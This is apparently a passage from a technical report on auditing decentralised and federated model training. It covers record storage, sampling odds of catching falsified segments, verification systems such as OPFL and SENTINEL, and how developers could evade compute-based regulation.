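| Part of the record | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting weights | 10 billion × 4 bytes | 40 GB |
| Workers' optimizer states | 16 × 2 × 40 GB | 1.28 TB |
| Workers' final weights | 16 × 40 GB | 640 GB |
| Total | | 1.96 TB |

The full run needs 1,000 times as much, or 1.96 petabytes. About two thirds of this is optimizer state, which only the replays use.

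The trainer can delete most of the record if a random draw selects segments after each round, with the same fixed probability for every segment. Once the checker has recomputed the round's average, the trainer keeps only the selected segments. Each needs 240 GB for the weights and optimizer state at its start and end, so 299 segments take up about 72 TB, less than 4% of the full record. But the checker has to follow the run as it happens, and an honest trainer loses the evidence that could settle a later dispute about a deleted round.

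### What 299 draws can miss

By the sampling formula, 299 draws give a 95% chance of finding a false segment when 1% of segments are false. How much cheating that covers depends on how many workers take part:

| False part of the run | False segments | Chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, one round | 1 | 1.9% |
| One worker, 10 rounds | 10 | 17% |
| All 16 workers, 10 rounds | 160 | 95% |
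| One worker, every round | 1,000 | Over 99.9999% |

If one company runs all 16 workers, the checker can reject the run after finding one false segment in any worker's share. If 16 independent parties each run one worker, the checker may want a 95% chance of catching any party that falsifies 1% of its own rounds. That takes 299 draws per worker, or 4,784 in total, and about 30% of the training compute.

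One false segment can do a lot of damage because the workers' weights are averaged. If all 16 workers should return a weight of 2 but one returns 18, the average is 3 instead of 2. The checker already reads all the final weights, so it can replay any segment with an unusually large change in addition to the random sample. A worker that stays within the usual range escapes this extra test but has much less influence on the average.

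Workers can also cheat together within the tolerance. Rounding errors from 16 honest workers should point in unrelated directions, so their average is typically about a quarter the size of a single error. If all 16 workers push their weights in the same direction by the full tolerance, the average also moves by the full tolerance. Outer momentum then repeats the push in later rounds. With μ = 0.9, the total shift is 10η_out times the tolerance, ignoring how later training responds. A checker can look for such a push by replaying all 16 segments of a few rounds and averaging the errors.

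### Records for asynchronous runs

Asynchronous training can come close to the benchmark scores of gradient averaging, as the Decoupled DiLoCo results suggest, but it needs a more detailed record because the system doesn't wait for every worker. For each merge, that record has to include:

- which updates the system merged, and which workers sent them
- the order of the merges, and the order of addition within each one
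- the version of the shared weights from which each update started
- how many steps and tokens went into each update, and how much weight it received
- which updates the system dropped or postponed.

An update's staleness is the number of merges between its start and its own merge. Many systems give stale updates less weight, so the order in which updates arrive affects the result. Suppose the shared weight is 2, and two workers that both started from it return changes of −0.2 and +0.6. The declared rule divides each change by 1 plus its staleness, so the change that arrives second is halved. If the first worker's change arrives first, the weight goes to 1.8 and then to 2.1. If the second worker's change arrives first, the weight goes to 2.6 and then to 2.5. The next local steps also start from different weights.

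A checker can recompute every merge from this record, but can't replay the arrival times. Sixteen updates can arrive in about 21 trillion orders, and each order gives a valid run. A trainer could try several orders and keep the most convenient result. To limit this, workers could send a hash of each update to an outside log as soon as they finish. That helps only if the workers are independent, because a trainer who controls them can delay one on purpose.

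*SoK*, a 2026 survey of verifiable federated learning by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, describes a log that could serve as a starting point for an audit. For each round, the log lists the updates that arrived, which ones the aggregator (the party that combines them) admitted, the weight each received and the resulting checkpoint. It ties every update to the checkpoint immediately before it. In an asynchronous run, the update would have to refer to an older version instead, and the trainer would have to keep that version available for replay.

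The sampling changes too, because some workers take more steps between merges than others. If every segment is equally likely to be selected, long segments get less scrutiny per step. Drawing segments in proportion to their number of steps corrects this.

### What clients and aggregators can prove

Rizzini and colleagues compare 13 systems by what they let a client (a worker in federated learning) or the aggregator prove. All 13 use zero-knowledge proofs or trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can sign a statement about the code they run. The survey's seven claims correspond closely to parts of the 16-worker audit:

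| Claim | Matching part of the audit | Systems that address it |
|---|---|---|
| The client used the data it committed to | Check the assignment and the replayed data | 2 |
| The client followed the declared training procedure | Replay the segment | 6 |
| The update is within agreed limits | Measure the size of each change | 5 |
| The update is not a copy from another round | Tie each commitment to its round | 1 |
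| The aggregator admitted the right updates | Confirm that all 16 workers are included | 2 |
| The aggregator combined them correctly | Recompute the average | 10 |
| Everyone sees the same result | Publish one set of hashes | 3 |

No system covers all seven parts of the audit. Most research has focused on proving that the average was computed correctly, which is the easiest part when the checker can see every worker's weights. The proof becomes much slower when the weights have to stay secret. With 32 clients, the zero-knowledge system zkFL took 15 minutes to prove one round's average for the image model ResNet-18 and 7.5 minutes to verify it. For ResNet-50, proving took 55 minutes and verifying took 27. A system based on trusted hardware averaged the updates of 40 clients for another image model, VGG16, in 2.7 seconds, but its users have to trust the hardware maker.

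Proving the local training is even harder. VerifiableFL, the most complete design in the survey, took 866 seconds per round to prove local training with GPT-2 and four clients, compared with 5 seconds to prove the average. It relies on a type of protected environment that Rizzini and colleagues say doesn't yet exist in ordinary hardware. Other systems prove something easier, such as that an update is not too large or that the resulting model reaches a given accuracy, but neither proof shows how the client produced the update.

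### Replaying private data: OPFL

The 16-worker audit assumes that the checker is allowed to see the training data. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption with secure multi-party computation. The client splits its data into random-looking shares and gives one to each member of a committee. The members can then compute a gradient together without any of them seeing the data.

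Clients commit to their data before training and to their gradient in every round. The committee checks all the gradients against these commitments and replays a random sample before they enter the average. Secure computation rounds numbers differently from a GPU, so the committee checks that the replayed gradient matches the client's within calibrated limits, much as OVIG does.

The tests covered an image network with 431,000 parameters and two language models, BERT-Base and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. For the language models, clients trained only a small set of added weights in the last two layers. With limits set from 100 calibration steps, OPFL accepted every honest step, and every attack failed, including those designed to stay within the limits. Calibrating on only 20 steps led OPFL to reject up to 32.4% of honest steps for BERT-Base.

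Private replay is slow. The team estimates that replaying 5,000 gradients, each on a single example, would take 1,920 seconds on a network of 61,700 parameters. Auditing 1% of them would take about 19 seconds, excluding communication, commitments and calibration. One segment of the 16-worker run passes 12.5 million tokens through a model about 160,000 times larger than that network.

Each client in OPFL also takes only one local step per round. Su and colleagues suggest extending this to several steps by having the client commit to its state after every step and the committee treat each step as a separate computation. For the 16-worker run, that would mean storing 480,000 states of 120 GB each, or about 58 petabytes. Workers could store less if their hardware could regenerate a requested state exactly.

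OPFL doesn't detect harmful data. A client who commits to poisoned examples and trains on them as declared will pass.

### Monitoring a run as it happens: SENTINEL

Sampling may find sabotage only after it has ruined the model. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for training in which each volunteer holds a few layers of the model. One worker's output is the next worker's input, so a corrupted message can also make honest workers later in the chain look suspicious.

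SENTINEL places trusted verifier nodes between the stages. Each node keeps a running average of the messages at its stage and measures how far each new message is from that average. The node sets its threshold from the usual spread of these distances. A worker is banned immediately if a distance is 100 times the threshold, or after five smaller violations. A worker can clear a violation with 100 clean steps in a row.

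The team trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with as many as 176 workers. The detector usually achieved an F1 score above 0.9. It caught the most damaging attacks more reliably than mild ones, which sometimes went undetected but did little harm to the loss. These results depend on honest first and last stages, an honest majority of workers at every other stage, and an initial period of training in which every worker is honest.

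SENTINEL protects a cooperative project from saboteurs among its workers. It doesn't repeat any computation, so it can't show an outsider that the project trained on the declared data. It also assumes that workers at the same stage share the same weights. If they took many local steps before averaging, their weights would drift apart, and messages from honest workers would vary more. The thresholds would then have to be looser or account for each worker's drift.

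### Which systems have handled several local steps

The survey's overhead comparison gives the number of clients and rounds but not K. Two of the systems it covers work with whole epochs of local training, which normally contain many steps. In SeTO, the server retrains randomly chosen epochs inside a protected environment and compares the result with the client's update. In zkPPFL, the client generates a proof for each epoch and links the proofs together.

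| System | Largest test | Local steps per round (K) |
|---|---|---|
| OPFL | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters, last two layers | 1 |
| SENTINEL | 4 billion parameters, 176 workers | Setup assumes shared weights, as with K = 1 |
| Training Witnesses | 2.02 billion parameters, two chips | 1 |
| SeTO | VGG19 on small images | Above 1 |
| zkPPFL | Small network on 75 flower measurements | Above 1 |
| VerifiableFL | GPT-2, 4 clients, 10 rounds | Not given in the survey |

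SeTO took about 21 seconds to check an update. The zkPPFL test used a tiny dataset but still needed 90,000 separate proofs, one for each example in each of 1,200 iterations.

Only SeTO and zkPPFL clearly had K above 1, and neither trained a language model. OVIG's replays of 2,000-step segments suggest that the length of local segments alone is not an obstacle, but those tests used one trainer and no averaging. The parts of the full audit described here work separately but still need to be tested together.

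### Training transcripts as a basis for rules

A regulator could require developers to keep such records, but would also need evidence that the records are complete. Shavit's 2023 proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, combines three measures:

- Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips.
- For every snapshot, the developer provides a training transcript that accounts for it.
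- Governments track the chip supply, so that nobody can build up a large hidden stock.

Inspectors could use this evidence to check whether a run followed rules about the amount of compute, the type of data or the share of reinforcement learning. The proposal describes a design and its open problems rather than a finished system.

Model averaging makes it harder to match snapshots to transcripts. In the 16-worker run, only one local step in 30 ends at a saved checkpoint. A snapshot from any other step contains one worker's temporary weights, or a slice of them, so the inspector has to know which worker, round and step it came from, then replay the segment up to that point. If the chip saved only a hash, the replay has to match bit for bit, because hashes can't be compared within a tolerance.

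Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI chips, and puts proof of training under "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but lacks working prototypes. That rating looks too pessimistic for small models trained with gradient averaging, because Liu and Sharma have since built a working system for them. The rating is more reasonable for a treaty, because a government might be able to break the disguised software their system depends on.

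According to Ansari, regulation in the EU, the US and the UK has relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. On-chip meters could provide one, but Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely. Inspectors can already visit data centres and examine cloud billing records and power use.

### When the record is incomplete

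Splitting a run among sites makes it easier to hide. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, which one organisation coordinates across several sites, from decentralised training, which has no central coordinator. In the distributed case, a regulator can demand the full record from that organisation. In a fully decentralised run, it's possible that nobody holds the full record or is able to stop the training, although no project was fully decentralised by 2025.

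A single organisation can also divide its run among cloud providers, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If a run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations were split evenly among 16 workers, each at a different provider, each provider would handle 5 × 10²⁴. No provider could tell from its own records that the model was over the threshold.

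Providers could look for customers who regularly exchange large amounts of data, but the providers would have to share information with each other. Model averaging makes this harder because workers exchange data less often. INTELLECT-1's workers, for example, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A trainer could also delay some exchanges to make the pattern less regular.

Even a flawless audit covers only the work that the trainer declared. To look for undeclared work, an inspector can compare the declared work with the chips' capacity. Suppose each of the 16 workers has 8 chips, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The declared run would then take about 2.7 days. If power records show that the chips were busy for 30 days, the declared run doesn't account for more than 90% of that time.

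Such a gap justifies investigation but doesn't prove secret training. Ansari points out that climate models and other heavy computing can use power in the same way, and that no published study gives the false-alarm rate. Classifiers that also use signals such as network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. The comparison also leaves out any chips the inspector doesn't know about. In 2023, Shavit noted that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his proposal needs.

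Some undeclared training can influence a model without leaving a gap in its record. A developer could secretly train a large model and use its answers as training data for a smaller, declared one. The smaller model would pass its audit because the answers are ordinary entries in its dataset. Ansari describes this as a way around compute thresholds. To find the larger model, an auditor would have to ask where the data came from and account for the chips that produced it.

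A developer can also change the model after the audit. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, or under 40 minutes on the same 128 chips in the example run. An inspector could easily miss that in a month of power records. Comparing the hash of the deployed weights with the hash of the audited model would reveal the change, if the inspector can confirm which weights the developer deploys.
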